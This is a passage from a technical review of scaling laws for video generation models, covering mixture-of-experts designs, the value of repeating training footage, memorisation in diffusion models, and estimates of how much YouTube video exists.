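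Balancing load evenly across experts may suit video less well than text, because neighbouring patches of a video are much more alike than neighbouring words. In *Breaking the Uniformity Trap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used segmentation masks to identify patches of the same object and found that a standard MoE scattered them across many experts. Their SplitMoE reserves 20 of 100 routed experts for semantic content, steers similar patches to the same experts within that group, and exempts the group from load balancing. It outperformed a standard MoE with the same number of active parameters. But they converted some layers of a trained dense model, so their comparison doesn't show how the two kinds of routing would develop over a full pretraining run.

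### The LingBot-Video experiments

Ma and colleagues first trained models with 64, 128 and 256 experts per layer, all with 1.4 billion active parameters. Training and validation loss both fell with each increase, but much less from 128 to 256 than from 64 to 128. More experts also use more memory and add communication between processors, so Ma and colleagues chose 128.

Ma and colleagues then compared many small experts with fewer large ones, keeping the total at 13 billion parameters. The model that used four of 64 experts per token had a higher loss throughout training than the one that used eight of 128, although it had slightly more active parameters (1.5 billion against 1.4 billion) and so used more compute per token. They attribute the difference partly to the number of possible combinations of experts, which is about 1.4 trillion for eight of 128 and only 635,376 for four of 64. Dong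 and colleagues found that smaller experts also worked better for images when total and active parameters were both fixed, with an FID of 1.78 for four of 32 small experts and 1.95 for one of eight large ones.

The 13-billion-parameter version of LingBot-Video had a clearly lower loss than a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, which needs about the same compute per token. A version with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, came close to a dense model with 14 billion. Both sparse models beat dense models with roughly twice as many active parameters.

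These savings are large, but Ma and colleagues measured them by comparing training curves and did not look for the best dense model that could be trained with the same total compute. A dense model with 14 billion parameters uses nearly five times as much compute per step as a sparse one with 3 billion active parameters, and a developer with that much compute might do better by training a smaller dense model on more footage.

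The same problem is more serious for the largest runs. Ma and colleagues trained four sparse models, with 13 to 120 billion total parameters and 1.4 to 11 billion active, and found that the larger ones had lower training loss at every comparable step. They call this predictable scaling, but at equal steps the largest model had used about eight times as much compute as the smallest. They also stopped all four runs before convergence for lack of resources. The curves show that the design still trains well at 120 billion parameters, but they can't provide a compute-optimal law for dividing a budget between model size and footage.

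Sparsity also saves less time in long videos than the parameter counts suggest. Ma and colleagues timed the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on sequences of about a million tokens. It ran at 0.97 times the speed of a dense model with 3 billion parameters, so routing added very little time. It was 1.50, 2.59 and 3.18 times as fast as dense models with 6, 14 and 30 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter dense model has ten times as many active parameters but takes only about three times as long, probably because attention takes up much of the time at that length and experts do not replace it.

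### Unused capacity and other sparse video models

Later work on the same model suggests that many of its experts are redundant. *DIET* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removed half of the 6,144 experts in the 30-billion-parameter version without retraining. For each expert, it calculated how the layer's output would change if the router had to send that expert's tokens elsewhere, then kept a set of experts that covered as many kinds of change as possible. The model file shrank from 57 to 30 gigabytes, and the score on VBench, a standard test of generated video, rose from 0.7941 to 0.8115.

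The rise does not show that the model improved, since Zhang and colleagues used benchmark scores to decide how many experts to keep in each layer. VBench may also miss losses in rare scenes or motions, where a large pool of experts should be most useful. Still, a model that can lose half its experts with no visible damage benefited little from them on ordinary prompts, which fits the small gain that Ma and colleagues saw beyond 128 experts.

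Commercial developers have also adopted sparse designs, but their models add little evidence about scaling. Zhang and colleagues describe Seedance 2.0, a closed model, as the first video generator to succeed through MoE scaling, and Sand AI's MAGI-2 as an open model with extremely fine-grained routing. Neither description includes a loss curve, a comparison with a dense model, or the amount of training footage.

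### Vision and text in one sparse model

Tong and colleagues fit compute-optimal exponents for sparse models. They drew separate IsoFLOP curves for dense models and for sparse models with 16 times as many experts as each token uses, counting only active parameters.

| Model | What it predicts | Size exponent | Data exponent | Data for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 | 39 times |
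| Sparse | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 | 59 times |
| Dense | Image features | 0.37 | 0.63 | 78 times |
| Sparse | Image features | 0.36 | 0.64 | 83 times |

Tong and colleagues conclude that sparsity helps reconcile vision and text data because it halves the gap between their size exponents, from 0.10 to 0.05. Between 1 billion and 100 billion active parameters, the best ratio of vision data to text data rises only about fivefold with the sparse exponents, compared with 14-fold with the dense ones, which makes it easier to train one model on both. But the gap narrows because text needs more data, while the need for vision data stays about the same or rises slightly, so the narrower gap doesn't help a developer who is short of footage.

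The quality gains were also uneven. At 10²¹ FLOP, the sparse multimodal model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 12.3 on web text, against 13.3 for the dense one. Their FIDs for images were almost identical, at 39.2 and 39.3. Images did benefit on some measures, though. In another comparison, with equal compute and a fixed design, switching from dense to sparse raised a prompt-following score from 0.57 to 0.63.

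Tong and colleagues studied a model with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active, and classified each of its 256 experts per layer by the tokens it mostly received. Far more experts specialised in text than in vision, although the training loss penalised uneven use. Text experts dominated the early layers, while later layers had more experts for vision or for both. The same vision experts were active whether the model was describing a picture or generating one, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer.

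Like the exponents, this division suggests that text needs more parameters and vision needs more data. It is weaker evidence about video, because the vision loss came from still images and the model received training video at only one frame per second, with each frame encoded separately. The fits by Ge and colleagues, which also came from sparse models, suggest that a model may need more capacity to predict smooth motion.

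### Specialising by noise level

In diffusion models, experts can also divide the work by noise level. The model determines a scene's overall layout at high noise and fills in detail at low noise. Wan 2.2, a later version of the Wan model, builds this division into its design. According to Xu and colleagues, all tokens at a given stage of denoising go to the same expert, so the model doesn't route tokens individually.

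Tong and colleagues tested whether a router would learn by itself to divide experts by noise level, and found little sign that it did. They split the noise range into ten bins and measured how much each vision expert's rate of use varied between them. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was typically about 0.15. It would be far higher for an expert active only at high or only at low noise.

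Two other teams did find specialisation. In Dong and colleagues' image model, the choice of experts changed with the noise level in the shallow layers and the last layer, while the layers in between specialised more by the type of object. Xu and colleagues' SplitMoE gave more weight to its semantic experts at high noise and more to its generic experts near the end of denoising, although its router did not receive the noise level as an input.

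The models differ in ways that could account for this. Tong and colleagues' model generated image-encoder features, which describe content more than fine texture. Dong and colleagues' model generated raw pixels and switched from low to full resolution partway through denoising. Its routing changed noticeably at that switch, so some of its specialisation may be a response to resolution. Xu and colleagues designed their model with two separate kinds of expert, so a shift in weight between them is a different finding from specialisation within an ordinary pool of experts.

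When Dong and colleagues gave the router the noise level directly, FID worsened from 1.78 to 2.10. In *Nucleus-Image* (2026), the Nucleus AI Team let the noise level influence the choice of expert in its image generator, but separated that choice from the way noise conditions the experts' own computation, because combining the two had made routing less stable. There is not yet a strong case that a video model needs experts for particular noise levels, though Wan 2.2 shows that the approach is workable.

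Splitting a model into high-noise and low-noise experts doesn't require more video, because the noise level changes from pass to pass and the same clip can train both. But each expert learns from only some of the passes.

### Where more experts stop helping

Liu and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the University of Toronto, increased the total number of experts in image generators while keeping the number of active experts fixed. The gains levelled off, which they call the "Sparsity Ceiling". In models trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, going from 256 to 1,024 experts changed FID by less than 1 per cent. In text-to-image models, validation loss stopped improving at about 128 experts. The models were still using 13 to 31 per cent of their parameters at the plateau, compared with 3 to 10 per cent in leading language models.

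Liu and colleagues found that the router spread the load almost perfectly evenly across experts in nearly all layers, which rules out neglected experts as the cause. However, the experts had not specialised. In one model, the researchers compared the sets of experts that different pictures activated, on a scale where 1 means identical use. Pictures of the same type of object scored 0.53 and pictures of different types 0.31, so even unrelated pictures shared many experts.

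Liu and colleagues blame the features that reach the router. If a model learns only to remove noise, or works with an autoencoder that learned only to reconstruct pixels, its features contain little information about what is in a picture, so the router can't sort tokens well. Their system, Repr-MoE, gets better features either by training the generator's internal features to match those of a frozen image encoder or by generating directly in a compressed space that such an encoder has shaped.

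Both methods removed the plateau. Going from 256 to 1,024 experts lowered FID by 7 to 23 per cent with alignment to an encoder, depending on which of seven encoders was used, and by 7 to 12 per cent with four semantically richer compressed spaces. Sharing of experts between different types of object fell from 0.31 to 0.08. The encoder that helped least had itself learned by reconstructing pixels, which supports the proposed explanation.

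Tong and colleagues had seen a similar contrast when they raised the total number of experts from 32 to 1,008, with 16 active. Diffusion loss kept falling when the model generated an image encoder's features, but levelled off when it used an ordinary autoencoder. LingBot-Video uses the Wan autoencoder, which compresses video for reconstruction, so its small gain beyond 128 experts may have the same cause, though nobody has yet shown this for video. Liu and colleagues name strong representations for video as an open problem. Their largest models have only about 1.1 billion active parameters, so the limit could move or disappear at larger scale.

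Dong and colleagues' models kept improving with more experts, without any help from an image encoder. With four active experts, FID fell from 2.28 to 2.03 to 1.78 as the total rose from 8 to 16 to 32. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, because 32 experts is well below the point where they saw gains stop. Together, the two results suggest that models can easily make use of the first few dozen experts.

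The routing method also matters. In the token-choice routing described above, each token goes to its highest-scoring experts. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead processes the tokens that score highest for it, up to a quota, so every expert has the same load but some tokens get more experts than others. *Nucleus-Image* uses expert choice with 64 routed experts per layer and about 2 billion of its 17 billion parameters active, and it matches or exceeds leading image models on three benchmarks. However, in a controlled test by Dong and colleagues, token choice achieved a better FID (1.78) than an expert-choice design (2.62), and both beat a dense model (2.95). The success of *Nucleus-Image* may owe as much to its 700 million curated images as to its routing.

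Using a frozen image encoder to remove the ceiling also makes training data harder to count, because the encoder has already learned from a large collection of images outside the generator's own training set. A video model that relied on such an encoder would get part of its visual knowledge from still images, which are far more plentiful than good footage. This could ease a shortage of video, though the encoder would contribute little about motion.

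### How sparsity moves the data limit

Sparsity affects the data limit mainly through the compute it saves, and estimates of that saving depend on which dense model the sparse one is compared with. Ge and colleagues found that a sparse model with 2 billion active parameters needed about 1.5 times less compute than a dense model with 2 billion parameters to reach the same loss. In the same series of experiments, their rules for transferring learning rates reduced compute by a larger factor, about 2.4. Liu and colleagues compared sparse models with larger dense ones and estimated a bigger advantage, partly by extrapolating beyond their largest dense model.

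| Study | Sparse model | Dense comparison | What the dense model needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 2 billion active, 8 of 56 experts | Same active size, trained longer | About 1.5 times the compute |
| Dong and colleagues | 0.63 billion active, 4 of 32 experts | Same active size, trained longer | 2.8 times the epochs, for equal FID |
| Liu and colleagues, without an image encoder | 0.17 to 1.1 billion active, 512 experts | Larger dense models | 2.6 times the compute |
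| Liu and colleagues, with an image encoder | 0.17 to 1.1 billion active, 512 experts | Larger dense models | 3.4 times the compute |

The Chinchilla formula shows what such a saving does to the demand for footage. Suppose a sparse model with N active parameters performs like a dense model with k times as many. The penalty for finite size becomes A/(kN)^α, and the penalty for finite data stays at B/D^β. Compute is still 6ND, because only active parameters cost anything. Minimising the loss as before gives

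D_sparse(C) = k^(α/(α+β))·D_dense(C) = D_dense(k·C)

A sparse model with budget C should therefore train on as much footage as a dense model with k times the budget. Setting this equal to the useful supply of footage, m·U, gives the budget at which data becomes the limit:

C_switch,sparse = C_switch,dense / k

The exponents cancel, so the result is the same for any footage the formula applies to. If k is 3, roughly what Liu and colleagues' figures suggest for images, data becomes the limit at a third of the dense budget. With the exponents Ge and colleagues fitted directly for video, the best exposure at a fixed budget would be about 1.65 times as large.

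The sparse model thus reaches its switching point, where data becomes the limit, with less compute than the dense model, but at the same loss and after using the same footage. This difference in compute is small compared with the uncertainty from rough counts of footage.

The derivation treats k as a constant, which would leave the data exponent unchanged. Tong and colleagues' vision results support this, since their exponent moved only from 0.63 to 0.64. The exponent shifted more for text, which suggests that the advantage of sparsity grows with scale there. The derivation also predicts that sparse models should train on more tokens per active parameter than dense ones, but existing fits don't support this. The optimal ratio for Ge and colleagues' sparse models is less than half what Chickering and colleagues found for dense image models. This is a poor test because the models differ in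 much besides sparsity, so the size of the effect remains unmeasured.

Forecasters also need to avoid counting the saving twice. Ge and colleagues fitted their constants to sparse models, so an estimate based on those constants already includes the benefit of experts and should not also be divided by k. An estimate based on the dense runs of Yin and colleagues or Besnier and colleagues should be divided by k if the future model will be sparse. For driving and robot footage, any value of k is a guess, because LingBot-Video trained on a mixture of internet and robot video and no paper covered here fitted a sparse scaling law to driving or robot footage alone.

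### Sparse models on repeated footage

All of this assumes that sparse and dense models use repeated data equally well, but a sparse model may memorise the data sooner. With eight of 128 experts active and loads balanced, each expert trains on a sixteenth of the tokens in every epoch. The full model also has about ten times as many parameters as a dense model that uses the same compute, which gives it more capacity to memorise the same clips. Earlier memorisation would make m smaller for a sparse model and lower the switching budget further than dividing by k implies.

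The compute-optimal fits don't show how sparse models respond to repeated data, because Ge and colleagues kept every run within one epoch. The available evidence is indirect and comes from ImageNet, where models are routinely trained on the same images for many epochs. Two sparse models kept improving there over hundreds of passes through a small dataset. The FID of Liu and colleagues' pixel-space model improved from 1.58 at 160 epochs to 1.44 at 320, and that of one of Dong and colleagues' models improved from 1.78 at 100 epochs to 1.54 at 320.

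However, FID is a poor detector of memorisation, since a model that reproduced its training pictures would score well. Dong and colleagues used extra regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting) after epoch 200 for their largest model, which has 3.7 billion parameters in total. This may mean that large pools of experts start to overfit, but the team did not train a dense model of the same active size for as long, so the total number of parameters may not be the cause. A direct test would train dense and sparse video models with equal active parameters on the same clips for increasing numbers of epochs, and compare their losses on unseen footage.

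## How often the same footage can be reused

A developer who runs short of footage can train on it again, but each further pass helps less. How fast the benefit falls determines m, the factor by which reuse stretches the supply of footage. Published estimates of the most that repetition can add range from the equivalent of one epoch of fresh data, in a fit for still images, to about 500 epochs, in a fit for text. Because m multiplies U in the switching budget, this uncertainty matters as much as uncertainty about the amount of footage.

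### What a further pass is worth

The standard formula comes from text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction δ of its remaining value each time the model meets it again. The first pass counts in full, the second for 1 − δ, the third for (1 − δ)², and so on. E epochs over U unique tokens are then worth

D' = U·[1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(E−1)]

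fresh tokens. Writing R* for (1 − δ)/δ and approximating the powers by an exponential gives

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−(E − 1)/R*))

D' replaces D in the Chinchilla law, and m is D'/U. While E is small compared with R*, D' is close to E·U, so repeated data is nearly as good as new data. With endless repetition, D' approaches (1 + R*)·U, so repetition can replace at most R* extra epochs' worth of fresh data.

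Ten epochs are worth about 9.9 epochs of fresh data if R* is 500 and 7.8 if it is 15. If R* is 1, they are worth only 2, and most of the compute is wasted. Reaching the ceiling would take unlimited compute. A developer who stops once another pass is worth half as much as a pass over fresh data reaches an m of roughly 1 + R*/2, which is 8.5 for an R* of 15.

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R* at about 15 from more than 400 dense autoregressive models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. Training for four epochs on the same data was almost as good as training on new data. Their largest model, trained four times on 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. They also found that surplus parameters lose their value faster than repeated tokens, so a developer short of data should add epochs faster than parameters. In a test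 with 25 billion unique tokens, a model 27 per cent smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal size reached a lower loss with the same compute.

The formula cannot predict that a model will get worse, because D' can level off but never fall. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In runs of 44 epochs, the loss started rising midway through training, and the formula badly underestimated the final loss.

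### Why diffusion models tolerate more repetition

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to 200 language models, half autoregressive and half masked diffusion. A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and learns to restore them from the rest. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters and trained for up to 800 epochs on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens.

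The fitted R* was between 494 and 513 for diffusion models, depending on the fitting step, and between 31 and 32 for autoregressive models. Repeated text stayed almost as good as fresh text for about 100 epochs with diffusion models, compared with about four with autoregressive ones. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and longer training made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and was not yet overfitting. The autoregressive R* is about twice what Muennighoff and colleagues found, although both teams used the same text collection and nearly the same training settings. R* is therefore a rough estimate even for one kind of model.

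Diffusion pays for this tolerance at the start. At the compute-optimal point for a single epoch, its loss was 10.65 against 7.07 for the autoregressive model, and earlier single-epoch studies had found that masked diffusion needs up to 16 times as much compute to catch up. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore calculated a critical compute, above which diffusion wins:

C_crit ∝ U^2.174

Doubling the unique text raises this compute threshold about 4.5-fold, and increasing it tenfold raises the threshold about 150-fold. For 100 million tokens, the formula gives roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on the order of ten thousand times the compute needed for one compute-optimal pass over the same text. A high R* is therefore useful only to someone with far more compute than data.

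Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute diffusion's advantage to random masking, which trains the model to predict the tokens of the same passage in many different orders. When they randomly dropped attention weights or masked input tokens in autoregressive models, the models still overfitted. But when they trained an autoregressive model on 16 different token orders, its loss came close to that of diffusion.

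Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* They trained models with about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. One was an ordinary next-token model trained with token dropout, which removes a random share of the input tokens. Its validation loss followed the diffusion model's almost exactly, and it averaged 47.98 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 48.08 for diffusion and 46.83 for plain next-token training. Standard regularisation did better than both token dropout and diffusion. Stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, brought the average to 49.95, and randomly switching off a tenth of the activations in the feed-forward layers brought it to 51.30.

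That is good evidence that diffusion itself does not make repeated text useful. It does not explain why masking failed in the earlier experiments. Gao and colleagues had at least 30 times as much unique text, and they drew a new dropout rate between zero and one for every passage. Weak masking failed for them too. A maximum rate of 0.1 did not stop the overfitting, but 0.3 did.

If the benefit comes from randomly corrupting the input, flow matching on video should share it, because it mixes fresh noise into a clip on every pass. A result from chemistry supports this. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) describes models trained for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of a dataset. After a certain number of passes, their loss stopped following the usual power law for fresh data, but data augmentation restored it. Fresh noise can postpone overfitting but cannot rule it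 out, because a network that perfectly minimised the flow-matching loss on a finite set of clips would reproduce those clips, however often the noise changed.

### Driving footage cut to 55 hours

Besnier and colleagues tested the effect of repeating video by holding the amount of training fixed while shrinking the pool of driving footage from 5,500 hours to 5.5. After 12.5 million samples, the loss was 0.0939 with the full pool and 0.0980 with 55 hours of footage, repeated for nearly 200 passes. With 5.5 hours and nearly 2,000 passes, the model failed to generalise and the loss was far higher. They describe repetition below roughly 200 passes as harmless.

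Repetition did some harm, raising the loss of the 135-million-parameter model by 0.0041. According to the size law fitted to the same family of models, lowering the loss by that much would take an increase to about 236 million parameters. That model would be 1.75 times the size and need about 1.75 times the compute at the same exposure. The harm is still remarkably small for a model trained without 99 per cent of the footage.

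The same numbers give a rough value of R* for driving video. On the fitted training curve for this model, a loss 0.0041 higher is equivalent to training on about 5 million samples instead of 12.5 million. The restricted pool held about 63,000 clips, so 200 passes over it were equivalent to one pass over about 80 times as many distinct clips, which implies an R* of about 90. If R* had been 15, as in text, the loss would have been near 0.12. The estimate is uncertain because the fitted curve gives a loss of 0.0962 for the full pool, while the restricted-footage test gave 0.0939. Other ways of reconciling the two figures give R* values from about 40 to 180.

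All of this evidence comes from one model with 135 million parameters. Besnier and colleagues expect new footage to matter again for larger models, which need more passes over the same corpus. Their final model is nearly 70 times as large. The validation clips came from the same supplier and mix of countries as the training clips. An average over such clips would barely reflect the loss of rare events, which are few in 55 hours of driving.

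### The opposite result for images

In 268 runs with mixture-of-experts models, Khandelwal and colleagues found that still images lose their training value quickly when repeated. Their fitted R* is 1.00 for vision and 1.76 for audio, though their refits on parts of the data put the vision figure at about 1.1 to 1.3. At an R* of 1.00, the second pass over a set of images is worth 63 per cent as much as a pass over new images, the third 23 per cent and the fifth 3 per cent. They advise developers to stop after two passes and put the remaining compute into new data or a larger model.

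The underlying vision comparisons are compatible with a somewhat smaller penalty for repetition than the fitted constant implies. All the vision repetition runs used 5 billion unique vision tokens, repeated up to five times in a 100-billion-token mixture with text. An R* of 1 makes five passes equivalent to about 10 billion fresh tokens. In the larger models, five passes did worse than 15 billion unique tokens, which is consistent with any R* up to about 2.5. For audio, the fitted constant understates the penalty, since it implies that five passes are equivalent to almost 13 billion unique tokens, but they matched only about 10 billion. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated these constants jointly with terms for interference between text, images and audio, so the constants may partly reflect that interference. Even an R* of 2.5, though, would be far below anything compatible with the driving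 result.

Their models predict the next token, while the driving model removes noise. This difference could well explain part of the gap, since switching from diffusion to next-token prediction lowered R* about sixteenfold in text. It can't explain all of it, because text models that predict the next token still have an R* of 15 to 31.

Discrete image codes are a weaker explanation, because words are discrete too, and the diffusion models with an R* near 500 trained on words. Image codes may still be less useful to repeat than words. The fitted loss floor is 5.67 for vision and 1.91 for text, with vocabularies of about the same size, so image tokens contain much more detail that no model could predict. On a second pass, a network can lower its training loss on such detail only by memorising it. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison of tokenizers.

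Khandelwal and colleagues found direct evidence that model size affects how well a model tolerates repeated data. For their two smallest models, with 457 and 875 million total parameters, two passes over 5 billion tokens gave almost the same results as one pass over 10 billion. The penalty for repetition grew with model size, up to 8.3 billion parameters. The driving model was smaller than any of these, so based on size alone, we would expect it to tolerate repetition well.

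Sparsity adds to the problem because sparse models overfit sooner than dense ones, at least in text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared dense and sparse language models with the same number of active parameters. They kept the total amount of training text the same, including repeats, while progressively reducing the amount of unique text. With 80 million active parameters, the dense model could repeat its data eight times with little damage. Repetition harmed the sparse models from four repeats onwards, though they still outperformed the dense model up to 16 and fell behind it only at 32.

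The damage from repetition depended on total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters fell between two sparse models with totals of 158 million and 244 million. Part of the reason may be that routers settle early. By the end of training, more than 95 per cent of tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, so each expert was trained repeatedly on the same small share of the data. But dropout reduced the overfitting without making the routing less rigid, and Jha and colleagues conclude that what the experts learn matters more than which tokens they receive. With strong random masking of outputs, sparse models beat dense ones even beyond 64 repetitions, although no method fully matched fresh data.

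Khandelwal and colleagues cite this work as a partial explanation of their result. It is only partial because the first few passes did little harm to sparse text models, while for images the third pass was already worth less than a quarter of a pass over fresh data. A next-token objective, large and sparse models, and image codes full of unpredictable detail probably all contribute to the conflict. An experiment could separate these causes by training a flow-matching video model of several billion parameters, in dense and sparse versions, on a shrinking pool of clips.

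| Study | Data | Model | R* | Worth of ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Text | Dense, next token | 15 | 7.8 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Text | Dense, next token | 31 | 8.8 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Text | Dense, masked diffusion | About 500 | 9.9 |
| Besnier and colleagues, implied | Driving video | Dense, flow matching, 135 million parameters | About 90 (40–180) | 9.6 |
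| Khandelwal and colleagues | Images with captions | Sparse, next token | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Audio | Sparse, next token | 1.8 | 2.7 |

None of these figures comes from general web video or robot recordings. For robots, the most useful hint is an experiment in which Jha and colleagues mixed one kind of repeated text with fresh web text. Repeating scientific papers did less harm when they were a small part of the mixture. A small share did not reduce the harm from repeating computer code, perhaps because code is less like web text. Developers might likewise be able to repeat a robot dataset more times if they mix it with similar fresh video, such as first-person footage of people handling objects.

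In the same study, one pass over raw web text gave a better model than 32 passes over the small fraction that a strict filter had kept. Jha and colleagues expect the best choice to lie in between, with a moderate filter and some repetition. A video developer who would otherwise repeat a strictly filtered set of clips dozens of times might do better by loosening the filter.

### Why one constant will not do for every model

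If larger models suffer more from the same repetition, a formula with a single R* for all sizes has the wrong shape. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose one that keeps unique data and exposure apart. In the symbols used here, with L_∞ for the irreducible loss and L₀ for the loss of a model that has learned nothing, it is

L = L_∞ + (L₀ − L_∞)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

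The first two terms of h, as in Chinchilla, measure the loss from a model that is too small and from training that is too short. The third is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with model size and shrinks with unique data but doesn't depend on the number of passes. More passes therefore reduce the second term but not the third, and at some point only new data or a smaller model will help. L is the lowest validation loss reached during training, so the law assumes that the developer stops before the model gets worse.

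Bryant and Liu fitted this law to four experiments of their own and five published sets of language model runs, then used it to predict runs with more compute or more data than those in the fit. It had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. On the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, its error for the models trained with the most compute was 0.060 in log loss, compared with 0.083 for the R* formula. Bryant and Liu's own experiments covered image classification, a physics simulation and short stories, so the law still needs to be tested on generated video.

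A developer with little footage is better off training a smaller model. In Bryant and Liu's example, which holds the total budget fixed, making unique data 1,000 times more expensive relative to compute shrinks the best model about twentyfold and raises the number of epochs from about 3 to about 1,250. They chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so only the direction of these changes applies to real models.

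Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, also found that the older formula fails. They measured how far the loss of language models rose above the Chinchilla prediction when they counted every repeated token as new. The excess grew more than proportionally with the number of repetitions, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets. Jha and colleagues report from the same work that a tenfold increase in weight decay, a form of regularisation, cut the overfitting coefficient by roughly 70 per cent at high repetition, though it made models trained for a single epoch somewhat worse.

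A larger dataset may tolerate more repetition. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves this for linear regression. The maximum number of useful passes grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, or with a power of the size when the data follow a Zipf law (a few patterns are very common and most are rare). The evidence from neural networks is less clear. When Jha and colleagues gave their 80-million-parameter models four times as many tokens, the same number of repetitions did about as much harm.

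An R* measured on a small model and a small dataset can therefore be too high or too low for a larger run. A larger model should lower R*, and a larger dataset may raise it. Model and dataset usually grow together, since compute-optimal training increases both, but no experiment on video shows which effect is larger. For driving footage, where the dataset is fixed and only the model grows, the implied value of 90 is more likely to be too high than too low.

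### When models begin to copy

A model can start to reproduce its training data while its validation loss stays flat. A diffusion model that fit its training set perfectly would copy it, but in practice diffusion models learn a smooth approximation first and learn the irregular details of individual samples much later.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured the delay between a model reaching its best image quality and starting to copy its training images. They trained small image generators on 128 to 32,768 faces, shrunk to 32 by 32 grey pixels, and counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. At a given model size, image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces there were. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps for every face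 in the training set, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces. Wider networks reached both points sooner, in proportion to their width.

Copying begins after a number of optimiser steps proportional to the number of distinct training samples. With a fixed batch size, this is a fixed number of epochs, about 150,000 in this case. Bonnaire and colleagues show that the delay depends on steps rather than epochs. When every step used the whole training set, so that each step was a full epoch, copying still began after a number of steps proportional to the number of faces. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same rule, with hardly any effect of batch size.

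With the batch sizes of 16 to 64 clips that Besnier and colleagues used, the 55-hour driving run made between 3 and 12 steps per clip, and the failed 5.5-hour run made between 31 and 124. Both runs stayed below 300 steps per clip, but this is weak evidence that the driving model wasn't copying, because it was many times larger than the face generators and larger networks copy sooner. The restricted-footage test reported only validation loss, which can't show whether the model was copying.

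An earlier warning sign is a gap between training loss and test loss at low noise, which opened some time before the first copies appeared in the experiments with faces. Averaging the loss over all noise levels can make this gap harder to see, particularly when developers sample heavy noise more often, as Besnier and colleagues did in training.

Most large generators probably stop training well before they start copying their training data. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) confirms that the training time before copying begins grows in proportion to dataset size, and concludes that large-scale training rarely runs long enough to reach that point. Even on a small dataset, copying can remain incomplete after long training. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023), a standard image generator trained on only 5,000 pictures copied noticeably,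 but after 40,000 epochs it still failed to reproduce a large portion of them.

*Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024) documents video generators that replicated training clips, in some cases by combining a memorised foreground with a memorised background. It says video models may be more prone to this than image models, partly because their training datasets are smaller. It also warns that copying can improve scores on common video quality metrics, as it can on FID for images.

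With synthetic data generated by known rules, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) shows that models copy common, typical samples first, even when no sample occurs twice in the training set. Up to a certain capacity, larger models also began copying sooner after learning the rules. In driving footage, the first copies would probably be ordinary stretches of road, which are hard to recognise as copies because so many look alike. A developer who plans hundreds of passes with a large model would need to compare generated clips with their nearest neighbours in the training set, and to track the gap between training and test loss at low noise separately from the average.

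## How much usable video exists

YouTube alone holds about 2.5 billion hours of video. The usable part is far smaller, because it includes only video that a developer can download, that passes the filters and that adds something new. Its size depends heavily on how strict the developer is. Driving datasets hold thousands of hours.

### Counting the videos on YouTube

In April 2025, YouTube said people had uploaded over 20 billion videos in total and were adding over 20 million a day, or about 7.3 billion a year. Neither figure measures running time, and outsiders have no public list to check them against.

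Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst made an independent estimate by guessing addresses. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier, which encodes one of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible numbers. The site's search engine ignores the difference between capital and small letters, so one query for a random identifier tests many identifiers at once. According to *How big is YouTube?*, each query covered about 32,000, and roughly one query in 50,000 found a video. These rounded figures imply

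1.8 × 10¹⁹ / (32,000 × 50,000) ≈ 11 billion videos

The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) gives a range of 10 to 14 billion public videos. The researchers' own estimate, from unrounded data, was 13.3 billion. The team has since adopted a faster method, described in *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026). YouTube also indexes the part of an identifier before a hyphen, so searching for a short random prefix finds videos much more often. A YouTube sample now takes a few hours, while a TikTok sample takes months.

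The research firm Omdia also samples YouTube. Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) gives Omdia's count as 29 billion videos on December 30, 2025, with a total running time of 280,000 years. That is about 2.45 billion hours, or five minutes per video.

Growth in hours is harder to estimate. In May 2011, YouTube (2011) reported that users were uploading more than 48 hours of video per minute, double the rate of a year earlier. Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025) gives the platform's figure as 500 hours per minute. Villalobos and colleagues already used that figure in 2024, so it may be out of date. At 500 hours per minute, YouTube gains about 263 million hours a year, or 11 per cent of its stock.

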